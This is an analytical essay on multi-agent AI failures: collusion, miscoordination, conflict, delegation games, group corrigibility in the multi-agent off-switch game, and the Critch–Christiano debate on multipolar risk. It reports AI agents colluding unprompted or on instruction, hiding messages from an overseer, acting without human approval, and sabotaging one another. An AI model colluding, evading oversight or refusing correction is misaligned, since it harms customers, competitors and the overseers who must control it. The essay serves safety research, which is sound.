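Nakamura and colleagues conclude that most models tend to collude without being asked. Their finding that 11 of 19 models were above zero is weak support for this, since about half would be above zero by chance even if the channel had no effect. The agent team's overall performance also stayed closer to normal under ordinary instructions than when the pair was told to favour itself.

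One of Nakamura and colleagues' examples of unprompted collusion looks like good teamwork. An agent tells its partner that it will take a high-priority job that suits its skills, and suggests that the partner choose another to avoid duplicating work. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot fully separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to communicate.

The results with explicit instructions are much clearer, but they show only that models will collude when told to. Even then, some agents planned to collude in their messages but then made ordinary decisions, which the researchers call "collusion on paper". A monitor that read only the messages would have overestimated the harm.

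### Who decides that cooperation is unwanted?

Idowu and colleagues use the term *boundary problem* for the difficulty of telling harmful collusion from useful cooperation. Agents with similar designs or training data may behave alike without coordinating, so matching prices do not prove collusion. A regulator that punishes every sign of coordination may also discourage useful cooperation.

Human regulators have faced this problem too. The European Commission found that container shipping companies were using public price announcements, which might seem helpful to customers, to signal future increases to one another. The Commission made the companies stop publishing price intentions they had not committed to, but did not fine them.

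Idowu and colleagues suggest that each field may need its own baseline for how competitors normally behave. They admit that for new uses of AI, nobody may know what normal competition looks like. A baseline would help an investigator show that two restaurants' agents had stopped competing, but someone must already have decided that restaurants should compete and that code reviewers should not approve each other's work without checking it.

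We could avoid that decision if we defined collusion by its effects on the players. *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (Rose, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2026) discusses a 2023 definition of this kind by Foxabbott and colleagues. Under it, agents collude against a victim if, compared with some other way of playing, all the colluders gain and the victim loses. If we include the diners as players, the restaurants' high prices count as collusion, because each owner's payoff rises from 2 to 3 while the diners' falls from 6 to 1.

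This definition also seems to cover football. When teammates start passing to each other, they gain at the other team's expense, but they aren't colluding. To exclude such cases, we have to add that teammates are supposed to cooperate, which again raises the question of what people want.

Rose and colleagues have a different objection. They doubt that language models' preferences are consistent enough for researchers to work out which agents gained and which lost. They also point out that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the victim was an outside company and no agent ended up worse off. Their own definition requires that the agents communicate and take harmful actions, and it lets an outside party, such as the platform's operator, decide which actions are harmful. This is practical, but the operator has interests too. A booking platform that takes a percentage of every bill might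 not consider expensive dinners harmful.

*CoopEval* (2026), which compares ways of sustaining cooperation among agents, appeals to a broader standard when it warns of cooperation that disregards other agents' interests and reduces collective welfare. Applying this standard requires choosing whose welfare to include. In the restaurant market, high prices reduce the total payoff from 10 to 7, so they count as collusion. If we include only the owners, the total rises from 4 to 6 and the same prices look like a success.

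*Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026) describes colluding agents as jointly misaligned with societal or legal objectives. Such agents may still be perfectly loyal to their principals, so the description does not imply single-agent misalignment in the narrow sense. It relies on a broader sense, which Hammond and colleagues declined to use, in which a system is aligned only if its conduct is also good for others.

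All of these definitions rely on a standard from outside the game, and "unwanted" has no definite meaning until someone chooses that standard. The choice also determines how much collusion overlaps with misalignment.

### Will more capable agents fail less?

Hammond and colleagues expect more capable agents to miscoordinate less, but think that conflict and collusion could get worse. The workplace experiment is weak evidence against the expectation about miscoordination. In it, o3 did much worse than the weaker o3-mini, and general ability had almost no relation to group performance across the eight models that Yadav and colleagues tested (a correlation of 0.16). But eight models are too few to rule out a trend, and much of the shortfall came from agents that withheld information.

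When software handled the information sharing, o3, o3-mini and GPT-5-mini all exceeded 90% of the best possible result. The lowest scores were 14% for GPT-4.1-mini and 26% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, both relatively cheap models. This fits the idea that competence reduces miscoordination among agents that share a goal, but competence did not ensure that they shared one. Explicit instructions for each step roughly doubled the performance of models that lacked competence, while a small bonus for sharing information helped those that withheld it.

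For conflict, the evidence shows no consistent trend from older to newer models. Affonso found that the models coordinated similarly well, scoring between 0.62 and 0.85, but that their willingness to cooperate depended heavily on the developer. Cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano among OpenAI's small models, but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions of Google's Flash models. Differences in how the developers train their models probably explain this.

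The evidence on collusion is more about whether models can collude than whether they are inclined to. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which one model had to hide a message in ordinary text so that another model could read it without an overseer noticing. GPT-4 succeeded 26% of the time and GPT-3.5 18%, while GPT-2 showed no such ability. Stronger models did better even though the overseers were equally capable. But the researchers had asked for the hidden messages, so the result does not show that stronger models are more likely to send them unasked.

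Some capabilities should reduce conflict but increase collusion. The two strangers and the two restaurant owners face the same payoffs. If their agents become better at making and keeping agreements, the strangers will stop hoarding tables, and the restaurants will keep their prices high. Hammond and colleagues recognise the benefit for conflict when they suggest that AI systems could help settle disputes by finding compromises and monitoring agreements. A general increase in capability could still worsen both problems.

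In *Institutional AI*, Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue that only miscoordination is a "proper failure", because the agents do not reach their objectives, so technical measures such as communication standards can help. They see conflict and collusion as direct consequences of agents maximising their own utility, a numerical measure of how much an agent values each outcome. Their remedy is a system of rules and penalties under which agents would not benefit from harmful behaviour.

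The remedy works in the strangers' game. An assistant that holds many tables gets its user 1 more than it would by booking one, whatever the other assistant does. Suppose the town imposes a penalty of 1.5 for holding many. If Ben's assistant books one table, Ana now gets 2.5 if hers holds many and 3 if it books one. If Ben's holds many, Ana gets 0.5 if hers does the same and 1 if it books one. Booking one table is now the better choice in both cases. For collusion, the penalty would have to fall on cooperation instead. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, reports a market simulation in which enforced penalties reduced severe collusion from 50% of runs to 5.6%, while a written ban had no reliable effect.

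However, conflict and collusion are less alike than the argument implies. If a failure means that agents fall short of their objectives, conflict is a failure too, because Ana and Ben each get 2 when both could have had 3. Neither assistant made a mistake, so the failure belongs to the pair. Only collusion is a success from the agents' point of view, because the colluding restaurants get what their owners want.

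Pierucci and colleagues also claim that, under certain conditions, agents will inevitably move towards harmful behaviour if it maximises their utility. Affonso's results make this doubtful if utility means the payoffs in the game. In ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro often cooperated before the last round but never in it, since its opponent could no longer retaliate. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, although it would have scored more by defecting. Claude's utility might include something besides the score, such as fairness. But if utility is whatever an agent pursues, the claim can't be used to predict which agents will end up in conflict.

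## What can go wrong if every agent is aligned with its principal?

Agents can each do exactly what their principals want and still leave every principal worse off than necessary, as happened when the strangers' assistants both hoarded restaurant tables. That example does not show how large the loss can be, or whether better alignment or more skill would prevent it. Sourbut and colleagues address both questions in their paper on delegation games, the most developed formal case for treating failures between agents as a separate category.

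### Two cars and two routes

The main example has two self-driving cars, each with one passenger. Each car can take the autobahn, for a payoff of 6, or the beachfront road, for a payoff of 2. If both cars choose the same road, congestion lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the autobahn or 2 on the beachfront road. Suppose each car's payoffs match its passenger's exactly.

| | Second car takes A | Second car takes B |
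|---|---|---|
| **First car takes A** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **First car takes B** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

Route A is better for each car whichever route the other takes. It brings 3 instead of 2 if the other car takes A, and 6 instead of 0 if the other car takes B. Both cars therefore take A, and the passengers get 3 each. If the cars took different routes, the passengers would get 4 on average, the highest possible average.

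The traffic jam is a conflict, in the sense of an outcome off the Pareto frontier, only if we allow lotteries. No cell of the table is better than 3, 3 for both passengers, because a split leaves one of them with 2. But if the cars flipped a coin to decide which gets the autobahn, each passenger would expect 4, the average of 6 and 2, and both would prefer that to a certain 3.

Even without a shared coin, each passenger has an expected payoff of 3.2 if each car independently takes A 80% of the time. Commuters who make the trip every day could take turns. If the passengers can pay each other, the one on the autobahn can give the other 2, which leaves both with 4 and involves no chance. Most real encounters offer at least one of these options, which is a good reason to allow them.

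However, all of them need some form of enforcement. The car that loses the coin flip gets 2 on the beachfront but could get 3 by joining the other car on the autobahn, so it will switch if it cares only about its own passenger.

### Four measures

Sourbut and colleagues define four measures for a delegation game, in which each principal hands all decisions to one agent. Each measure runs from 0 to 1.

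**Individual alignment** compares an agent's payoffs with its principal's. Doubling every payoff, or adding 10 to each, leaves a player's preferences unchanged, so the comparison begins by rescaling both sets of payoffs to a common baseline and size. If û′ and u′ are the rescaled payoffs of principal and agent, and m measures the size of a set of payoffs, then

IA = 1 − ½ m(û′ − u′)

The difference is 0 for identical preferences and 2 for exactly opposite ones, which is why the formula halves it.

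**Individual capability** measures how well an agent responds to what the others are doing. Their behaviour determines the best and worst payoffs the agent could get. If it falls short of the best by a fraction ε of the gap between the two, its capability is 1 − ε. When one car is on route A, the other has a capability of 1 if it also takes A and 0 if it takes B, even though taking B lowers its payoff by only one point.

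**Collective alignment** compares each agent with an imaginary agent that cares only about the welfare of the whole group:

CA = 1 − Σ s<sub>i</sub> m(μ − u′<sub>i</sub>)

Here μ is the imaginary agent's rescaled payoffs, and s<sub>i</sub> is agent *i*'s share of the total size of all the agents' payoffs, so an agent with more at stake gets more weight.

**Collective capability** is about how far the agents can get beyond what self-interest alone would produce. Let w<sub>0</sub> be the average welfare in the worst Nash equilibrium and w<sub>max</sub> the highest average welfare available. Perfectly rational agents with a collective capability of CC achieve at least

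w<sub>0</sub> + CC × (w<sub>max</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)

For the cars, w<sub>0</sub> is 3 and w<sub>max</sub> is 4. Two cars that both take A have a collective capability of 0, and two cars that split up have a collective capability of 1, whether they do so through a promise, a message or a traffic law.

Sourbut and colleagues prove that we can fix any three of these four measures and still find a game in which the fourth takes any value we choose. Perfect alignment between each agent and its principal therefore doesn't guarantee any level of cooperation among the agents.

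The proof supports a separate category, though less strongly than it may seem. Sourbut and colleagues listed independence as a requirement before they wrote the definitions. The proof shows that we can separate the four concepts, but not that they vary independently in real systems, where one training method might raise or lower several of them together.

### From miscoordination to conflict

The boundary between miscoordination and conflict depends on how similar the agents' objectives are, and a result from economics provides a way to vary that similarity. Kalai and Kalai (2011) show in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited* that every two-player game is the sum of a common-interest game, in which both players receive equal payoffs, and a zero-sum game. For each outcome, the common-interest payoff is the average of the two players' original payoffs, and each player's zero-sum payoff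 is their original payoff minus that average.

| Outcome | Payoffs | Shared part | Opposed part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cars take A | 3, 3 | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| First takes A, second takes B | 6, 2 | 4, 4 | 2, −2 |
| First takes B, second takes A | 2, 6 | 4, 4 | −2, 2 |
| Both cars take B | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

If the cars had only shared interests, they would want to split up and would not mind which of them went where, so they could fail only by miscoordinating. If they had only opposed interests, each car would want the autobahn to itself.

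We start with the shared part and gradually increase the weight on the opposed part. A weight of 1 gives the original game. We calculate the collective alignment figures below with the formula above, using the measure of size from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments.

| Weight on the opposed part | Payoffs if the cars split up | Collective alignment | Best response to a car on route A |
|---|---|---|---|
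| 0 | 4, 4 | 1 | B |
| 0.25 | 4.5, 3.5 | 0.79 | B |
| 0.5 | 5, 3 | 0.60 | A or B |
| 1 | 6, 2 | 0.35 | A |

The cars' objectives diverge gradually, but their behaviour changes abruptly at a weight of 0.5. Below 0.5, both cars do better taking different roads, whichever car takes which, than sharing a jammed autobahn, and an announcement can prevent the jam. Once the first car credibly announces that it is taking A, the second car's best response is B, although both may still rush to announce first. Above 0.5, the second car follows the first onto the autobahn whatever it hears, and only an enforceable agreement will keep it off.

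This threshold could supply the cut-off that Hammond and colleagues leave open. A failure would be miscoordination if communication alone could fix it, and conflict if the agents also needed a way to hold each other to a deal. This would at least be useful to a designer, since the two cases call for different remedies. But it would classify some games with slightly different objectives as miscoordination, even though they are strictly mixed-motive.

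Kalai and Kalai instead wanted to work out what two players should settle on if they can sign binding agreements and pay each other. In their example, two hot-dog vendors can each set up at an airport with 80 customers or a beach with 200. One vendor earns $3 per customer and the other $1, and they divide the customers equally if they choose the same place. Without an agreement, both go to the beach and earn $400 between them. If the less profitable vendor moves to the airport, the total rises to $680. Their solution gives $440 to the first vendor and $240 to the second, so the first has to pay the second $160 for moving.

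For the two cars, the same method gives each passenger 4. But the solution relies on binding agreements and side payments, and aligned agents that belong to strangers may have neither.

### How large can the loss be?

Even when every agent is aligned with its principal, the principals can lose almost all the welfare they could have gained. Sourbut and colleagues prove that for any number x above 0, however small, there is a game with two players and two actions in which both agents are perfectly aligned and perfectly rational, but the principals lose a fraction 1 − x of the range between the worst and ideal levels of welfare at the only equilibrium.

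We can see how by changing the numbers in the restaurant game. Suppose Ana and Ben get 99 each if both assistants book one table and 1 each if both hold many. If only one assistant holds many, its user gets 100 and the other user gets 0. Whatever the other assistant does, each assistant still gets its user 1 more point by holding many. So both hold many, and each user gets 1 instead of 99. If holding many gained a user even less than 1 point, each user's loss would be even closer to the full 100 points.

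Nearly identical objectives don't rule this out either. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games, collective alignment approaches 1 as the number of actions grows, while the loss in the only equilibrium approaches the full range. The traveller's dilemma has this property. In it, an airline loses identical suitcases belonging to Ana and Ben, and asks each user's assistant separately to claim a whole number of dollars between 2 and 100. It pays both users the lower claim, then takes $2 from whoever claimed more and gives it to whoever claimed less.

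Ana and Ben want almost the same thing, which is for both claims to be high. But if Ben's assistant claims $100, Ana's can get $101 by claiming $99. Ben's would then do better by claiming $98, and the same reasoning continues down to the only equilibrium, where both claim $2. If the airline raised the maximum to $1,000, the users' payoffs would be even more alike, and they would lose even more.

These proofs establish that bad games exist, but not how often agents will meet one. They also assume that agents play a Nash equilibrium. Kalai and Kalai note that people in experiments have repeatedly departed from it. Some language models do too. Affonso found that Claude Opus 4.6 kept cooperating in the last round of a repeated game. Two assistants that both claimed $100 would serve their users much better than game theory predicts.

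For the general case, Sourbut and colleagues derive an upper limit on the principals' loss. In their theorem, ŵ<sub>max</sub> is the best average welfare the principals could have had and ŵ is what they get:

ŵ<sub>max</sub> − ŵ ≤ (4K/n) Σ m̂<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>) + r[(w<sub>0</sub> − w<sub>ε</sub>) + (1 − CC)(w<sub>max</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)] + R

The right-hand side adds up several sources of loss:

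- **(4K/n) Σ m̂<sub>i</sub>(1 − IA<sub>i</sub>)** covers misaligned agents. The number of principals is n, m̂<sub>i</sub> is the size of principal *i*'s payoffs, and K is a constant that depends on how we measure size.
- **w<sub>0</sub> − w<sub>ε</sub>** covers individual mistakes, where w<sub>ε</sub> is the worst welfare that agents of limited rationality might end up with.
- **(1 − CC)(w<sub>max</sub> − w<sub>0</sub>)** covers agents that fail to cooperate.
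- **r and R** deal with units. The factor r converts agents' payoffs into principals' payoffs, and R corrects for conversion rates that differ from one pair to another.

When every agent is perfectly aligned and rational, the terms for misalignment and individual mistakes are both zero, leaving only the term for cooperation. For the two cars, this term is (1 − 0) × (4 − 3) = 1. This matches the passengers' actual loss, since they get 3 on average and could have had 4. Making either car more aligned or better at driving would not recover this loss.

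Even excellent cooperation cannot give both passengers their ideal outcome, which is to be alone on the autobahn. That outcome is worth 6 to each of them, but the best average they can reach is 4. Sourbut and colleagues prove that this gap between the ideal and the attainable shrinks to zero as collective alignment approaches 1. The taxonomy has no name for the gap, and probably should not, because it arises simply from two people wanting the same road.

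Individual mistakes can also do far more damage in a group than alone. In some games, perfectly rational agents would reach the ideal outcome, but agents that are each very slightly irrational might end up close to the worst one. Sourbut and colleagues add that in many games, slight irrationality does less damage than this.

The correction R affects whether good cooperation between agents benefits their principals. Suppose the first passenger is on the way to hospital and has twice as much at stake, so that the autobahn is worth 12 instead of 6 and the beachfront 4 instead of 2. The first car ranks the outcomes as its passenger does, so it is perfectly aligned, but its own payoffs are still 6 and 2. Both ways of splitting up give the cars a total of 8, so they have no reason to prefer either. If the first car takes the beachfront, the passengers get 4 and 6, for an average of 5. If it takes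 the autobahn, they get 12 and 2, for an average of 7.

Aligned and fully capable agents guarantee only that the principals end up somewhere on their Pareto frontier. To reach the best point on it, the agents also have to know how much each outcome matters to each principal relative to the others.

### Do the experiments and assumptions support the theory?

Sourbut and colleagues tested the theory on randomly generated games. They varied one of the four measures at a time, kept the other three at 0.9, and at every step generated 25 games with about ten outcomes each. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. In these small games alignment mattered more than capability. They attributed this to coordination being easier when there are few options. The same pattern held in games with up to 1,000 outcomes, although the theorem's limit became looser.

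The rising curves are only modest evidence. The researchers calculated which outcomes were consistent with a given level of capability and averaged over them, without having agents play the games. Higher collective capability was therefore bound to mean higher welfare for the agents. The experiments check that the mathematics behaves sensibly, but they can't show how much of the harm from real AI systems would come from poor cooperation.

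A further test checked whether an observer could estimate the four measures from a sample of outcomes. Alignment was much easier to estimate than capability. To judge capability, an observer has to know what the agents could have achieved but did not, and has to see them both alone and together. Developers who test one agent with one user cannot estimate collective capability.

Several assumptions limit the results. The theory assumes that each principal has exactly one agent, which excludes a company that runs ten agents on one project. It also assumes that principals hand over every decision, so a passenger can't see the traffic and tell the car to change route. And because it averages payoffs across people, a payoff of 6 must mean the same for one passenger as for another. The hospital case shows what goes wrong when payoffs aren't comparable.

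Choosing the average is a value judgement. Sourbut and colleagues say, fairly, that their concepts do not depend heavily on this choice, but it can determine the verdict on a particular outcome. If we judge each outcome by the passenger who does worse, a jam on the autobahn scores 3 and a split scores 2. The cars' selfish choice is then the best outcome in the table, and they can improve on it only if they can flip a coin or take turns.

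### Can agents that accept correction alone refuse it together?

So far, each agent has known exactly what its principal wants. Real agents are less certain, and a principal will want to be able to stop them when they are wrong. Researchers call an agent *corrigible* if it allows people to oversee it, correct it and shut it down. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) find that a group of corrigible agents may not be corrigible as a group.

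The starting point is a 2017 model of a single agent, the off-switch game. The agent can act at once, shut itself down, or wait for a human to approve the action or switch it off. Suppose the agent estimates that an action has a 60% chance of helping its principal by 10 and a 40% chance of doing harm of 10. Acting is worth 2 on average, and shutting down is worth 0. If the agent waits and the human knows which case it is, the human switches it off in the harmful case, and the average is 6. An agent that cares only about its principal's interests will therefore wait, because it is unsure what those interests are.

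Waiting is less attractive if the human makes mistakes. Agrawal and colleagues work out exactly when an agent still prefers it, assuming that its belief about the value of the action follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how error-prone the human is, the agent waits when

|μ| ≤ σ² / 2β

It defers if it is unsure enough, relative to how strongly it expects the action to be good or bad and how unreliable it thinks the human is.

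In one thought experiment about what a second agent can change, two countries' AI systems both detect a threat to the world's undersea cables. Each system can act immediately, wait for approval, or shut down.

| | Second system acts | Second system waits | Second system shuts down |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First system acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **First system waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **First system shuts down** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

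If the other system is shut down, each system prefers to wait, because waiting earns it 5 and acting earns it 4. Agrawal and colleagues call such systems individually corrigible. When both systems are running, there are two equilibria: both wait and get 6 each, or both act without permission and get 3 each. The second is an equilibrium because a system that waits while the other acts gets only 2. They call a group corrigible only if every agent is willing to wait in every equilibrium, so this group is not corrigible.

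The bad equilibrium is possible but far from inevitable. On these payoffs, a system that is sure its rival will not shut down should wait if it puts the chance that the rival will also wait above one in three. The two systems lack confidence in each other. A reliable way to show that a system is waiting for its human would be enough to avoid the bad equilibrium, without either country changing its system's goals.

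The example illustrates the idea, but it isn't an instance of the paper's general model. In that model, the agents and the human all receive the same payoff, and the agents differ only in what they believe about it. The result depends on how the effects of two actions combine:

- **If the effects simply add up,** individual corrigibility carries over to the group, however many agents there are. One agent's action adds the same amount to all of the other's options, so it has no influence on the choice between them.
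- **If the effects do not simply add up,** two individually corrigible agents may have an equilibrium in which they do not both wait.

For example, let σ and β both be 1, so that an agent waits if it expects its action to be worth between −0.5 and 0.5. Two agents each expect their own action to be worth 0.4, so each would wait if it were alone. Suppose that carrying out both actions brings a bonus of 0.15. If one agent goes ahead, the other's action adds 0.55, which is above 0.5, so the other goes ahead too, and this makes it an equilibrium for both to act without permission.

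Agrawal and colleagues conclude that safe composition is a "knife-edge" case that breaks with slight departures from simple addition. They are right that any such departure will make some agents fail. But a bonus of 0.05 would leave the agents in this example at 0.45, still willing to wait. Small interactions between actions are dangerous mainly when agents were already close to acting alone.

The failure in this general model also depends on human error. As β approaches 0, the range in which agents defer grows without limit, so an agent that trusted its human completely would always wait. In the cable example, the rival may get there first while the agent waits, and a perfect overseer who took ten minutes to reply would not remove that risk. The general model therefore points to better human judgement as the remedy, while the example points to credible restraint between rivals.

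There is little other work on the question. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) had already modelled two agents that can always ask a human for supervision, including a case in which one agent defends against the other. Agrawal and colleagues consider these cases simpler and more specialised than their own. Their main analysis covers only two agents that each choose once, at the same time, without communicating. They leave open whether more agents would make the problem worse and whether communication would help.

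This kind of failure is hard to place in the taxonomy. The cable crisis is a mixed-motive game that ends off the Pareto frontier, so it is a conflict. In the general model, the agents have the same objective, so the nearest label is miscoordination. But in both cases the humans lose control over their own agents, which is usually the concern of single-agent alignment. Anderson cites the result as one of several signs that safety properties often fail to carry over from individual agents to groups.

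### Would aligned AI have only the problems people already have?

A serious objection to emphasizing these risks is that people already get stuck in traffic, overfish lakes and start wars that nobody wanted. If aligned agents merely inherit these problems, it may be better to concentrate on alignment and let people deal with the rest as they always have, with the help of trustworthy AI. A 2021 debate between the AI safety researchers Andrew Critch and Paul Christiano was largely about this question.

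Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several stories of human extinction in which no single person or machine is to blame. In the "Production Web", companies adopt AI tools that can do a manager's job, and companies that keep people in charge fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with one another, and for a time they supply everybody with cheap goods. People come to depend on these companies, while regulators cannot follow what they are doing. Eventually the companies use up the farmland, water and oxygen that people need but machines do not.

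Critch retells the story with engineers losing their jobs before managers, and again with banks that automate themselves to keep up. The ending is the same each time because competition drives the process, no matter who carries out each step. Critch compares it to friends walking to a restaurant. If one wanders off, the others keep going, and it doesn't matter who is in front. It may be easier to talk the whole group out of dinner than to stop one member from going. Similarly, aligning or shutting down one company's AI may not stop the process. Critch recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against human extinction and reducing the competitive pressure on them.

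Christiano replied that the systems in this story are misaligned in the ordinary way. A company whose AI was aligned with its shareholders could automate everything, trade with other automated companies and match their efficiency. It would then spend the proceeds on things its shareholders wanted, presumably including oxygen to breathe. An aligned AI chief executive would also tell the board where events were heading. If none of this happens, the shareholders have lost control of their own systems, which alignment research is meant to prevent.

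Critch answered that the boards would give up control voluntarily. At first the AI executive would check in with its board regularly, but the meetings would slow the company down, so the board would tell it to act with less and less guidance. Each board would want the others to stop but would be afraid to stop alone. Critch considered such a system highly, though imperfectly, aligned because it was following instructions. Christiano considered a system misaligned, in the textbook sense, if it keeps its principal happy day to day while moving further and further from what the principal really wants.

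Much of the disagreement is therefore about what alignment means, and it resembles the question of whether Ana would be ashamed of her assistant's bookings. If a principal wants whatever it last asked for, the boards' agents are aligned, and their race is a cooperation problem that perfect alignment would not prevent. The agents are misaligned if a principal instead wants what it would choose with a full view of the consequences. The race is real in both cases, but in the second, perfect alignment would prevent it.

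Christiano and Critch also disagreed about how much a company would lose by continuing to care about people. Christiano thought the loss would be tiny. In one example, most of the economy reinvests 99% of its income while one cautious investor reinvests 95% and spends the rest on human needs. He estimated that the cautious investor's share would fall by about half by the time the economy had grown ten-thousandfold. If wealth grows in proportion to the fraction reinvested, the loss is nearer a third, which strengthens his argument. Critch expected ruthless organisations to win much sooner, because others would copy them and because they would cooperate with organisations like themselves. Christiano asked why companies that compete for profit would cooperate so well when the people who own them could not, and Critch did not give a detailed mechanism.

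Christiano's argument about the Production Web is stronger than Critch's. The story requires either misaligned systems or a large competitive penalty for serving people, and Critch did not show that the penalty would be large. But Christiano's objection does not apply to the cases that Sourbut and colleagues describe. He accepted that aligned systems are not automatically good at bargaining. He claimed that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be very similar to coordination among people, so better human institutions would generally help more than technical research on how AI agents learn to interact. Critch disagreed, citing smart contracts, which are agreements that software enforces automatically, as a technical invention that changed how people can cooperate.

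Another of Critch's stories is harder to blame on misalignment. In the "Flash War", two countries deter each other with systems that retaliate automatically against any attack. One system malfunctions and sets off a war that kills everyone. Each system may have been built to do what its government wanted. A critic can reply that a truly capable and honest system would have warned its government, and that governments have so far avoided nuclear war. The first point holds only if the systems are competent enough to foresee the disaster and their governments listen. Aligned systems that were overconfident about military strategy could sincerely recommend automatic retaliation.

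Even very capable systems could have trouble bargaining. Each of the two cars prefers the split in which it gets the autobahn, so each has a reason to commit to that route first. If both commit, they are back in the jam. Greater intelligence does not settle which of them should give way, and two agents built by different developers may have different ideas of what is fair or of how stubborn the other will be.

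The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* argues that aligning AI systems is not enough to address the risk of catastrophic bargaining failure, and that leaving the problem for the systems to solve is unsafe. According to the paper, today's developers are better placed to coordinate than the more far-sighted agents that will succeed them. The developers could build separate systems that are compatible enough to avoid costly conflict, or build one joint system. A joint system would not compete with other systems from the same developers, but they would first have to agree on its goals.

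## Where do harms among one developer's own systems fall?

Failures among one company's agents can be miscoordination, conflict or collusion, depending on whom each agent serves and what its principal expected of it. Hammond and colleagues sort failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate, not by who built them. Agents from the same developer may share nothing but a model, whereas a joint system built by several developers would have one set of goals.

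### Three arrangements

In the simplest arrangement, one principal runs several agents. A restaurant group might use one agent for bookings, another for deliveries and a third for the staff rota. Hammond and colleagues suggest several reasons to divide work this way. Some parts of a job must be done separately but simultaneously, the whole job might be too complex for one agent, and a spare agent can carry on if another fails.

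In a different arrangement, many users each have an agent that runs on the same company's model, as Ana and Ben may.

A principal may also run several instances and want each to work alone. A bank that asks five agents to check a payment wants five separate opinions, and a developer that gives a thousand agents the same exam wants to know what each can do unaided. Even well-meant cooperation would spoil the result in both cases.

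| Arrangement | Agents' objectives | Place in the 2025 scheme |
|---|---|---|
| One principal runs several agents on a joint task | Identical, if all goes well | Miscoordination |
| Many users' agents run on one company's model | Usually overlapping | Conflict, or collusion if the agents should be competing |
| One principal runs instances that should work independently | Any | Collusion |
| Any of these, when copies of one model make the same mistake | Any | No failure mode of its own; a risk factor, under network effects |

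The developer matters more for remedies. Hammond and colleagues warn that when agents belong to independent, self-interested parties, interventions that rely on changing the agents' objectives or giving them all the same learning algorithm are unlikely to help. A developer whose model is on both sides of an encounter can change both agents at once. For example, it could train every copy of its assistant to book one table at a time, which would end the hoarding among its own customers. But a rival developer's customers could then take the tables this frees up.

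### What follows when agents share a principal?

Suppose a company ranks all possible outcomes and each of its agents is perfectly aligned with it. Let û be the company's payoffs and u<sub>i</sub> the payoffs of agent *i*.

1. If the company prefers outcome x to outcome y, then û(x) > û(y).
2. A perfectly aligned agent ranks outcomes as the company does, so u<sub>i</sub>(x) > u<sub>i</sub>(y) for every agent.
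3. The same reasoning applies to every pair of outcomes, including ties. All the agents therefore rank the outcomes identically, and they are playing a common-interest game.

Agents whose only goals are the company's cannot be in conflict with each other, because conflict requires a mixed-motive game. They also cannot collude against the company, though an outsider might still object to their cooperation. Of the three multi-agent failures, only miscoordination can therefore occur within the company.

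So if one principal's agents come into conflict, at least one of them has an objective that differs from the principal's. Such conflict is evidence of single-agent misalignment.

In the delegation games that Sourbut and colleagues studied, every principal has its own agent, and perfect alignment does not guarantee any level of cooperation. With a single principal, however, the measures are no longer independent, because if every agent's individual alignment is 1, collective alignment must be 1 too.

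Two aligned agents can rank every outcome identically and still disagree about what to do because they have different information. Suppose the restaurant group's website slows down. One agent thinks someone is attacking the site and shuts it down, while another thinks it has crashed and restarts it. They may undo each other's work all night, though both want a working website. This looks like conflict but is miscoordination, and a single message between the agents might end it.

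A harder case is an agent whose objective amounts to "I must finish my task". Suppose two agents must each produce a report by noon on a shared computer that has time for only one. Their objectives are worded the same but differ, because "my task" refers to a different report for each agent. The company would want the more urgent report, so an aligned agent with the less urgent one would step aside. An agent that refuses is misaligned, but testing it alone would not reveal this, because finishing its report is then exactly what the company wants.

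The fault may also lie in the instructions. The Claude instances that sabotaged one another in Anthropic's experiment had incompatible orders, so they could not all have followed them and still served one principal's wishes.

Finally, an organisation may not have a ranking for its agents to share. Suppose three managers vote on which of three projects to do first. One prefers A to B to C, another prefers B to C to A, and the last prefers C to A to B. Majorities then prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, so the company has no consistent ranking. The agents then serve three principals instead of one, and may again conflict.

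### Governed systems and their failures

Companies that own all their agents still have many problems with them, according to *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025). The Gradient Institute report, supported by the Australian government, covers *governed systems*, in which a single organisation controls how every agent is set up and deployed. It excludes open markets and hostile outsiders, and focuses more on unreliable agents than on deceptive ones.

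They describe six failure modes and illustrate each with an invented case. The last column below gives the nearest match in the 2025 taxonomy.

| Failure mode | Illustration | Nearest match |
|---|---|---|
| Cascading reliability failures | A forecasting agent misreads 10.5K on a chart as 105K, and other agents order materials, reorganise the factory and book trucks accordingly | Network effects |
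| Inter-agent communication failures | An engineering agent calls a fragile substation "stable", a publicity agent announces that power is back, and the surge in demand causes a worse blackout | Miscoordination |
| Monoculture collapse | Five fraud-detection agents built on one model all miss the same new scheme | Network effects |
| Conformity bias | A panel of agents planning a product launch falls in behind one member's enthusiasm for social media | Destabilising dynamics |
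| Deficient theory of mind | One agent orders a mountain of games consoles while another raises the price by 250%, and neither considers what the other will do | Miscoordination |
| Mixed motive dynamics | An agent in charge of stock and an agent in charge of cash obstruct each other | Conflict |

Most harms among one developer's own systems are failures of competence. Reid and colleagues write that agents usually "fail incompetently", and that mixed motives are the main case in which they "fail competently".

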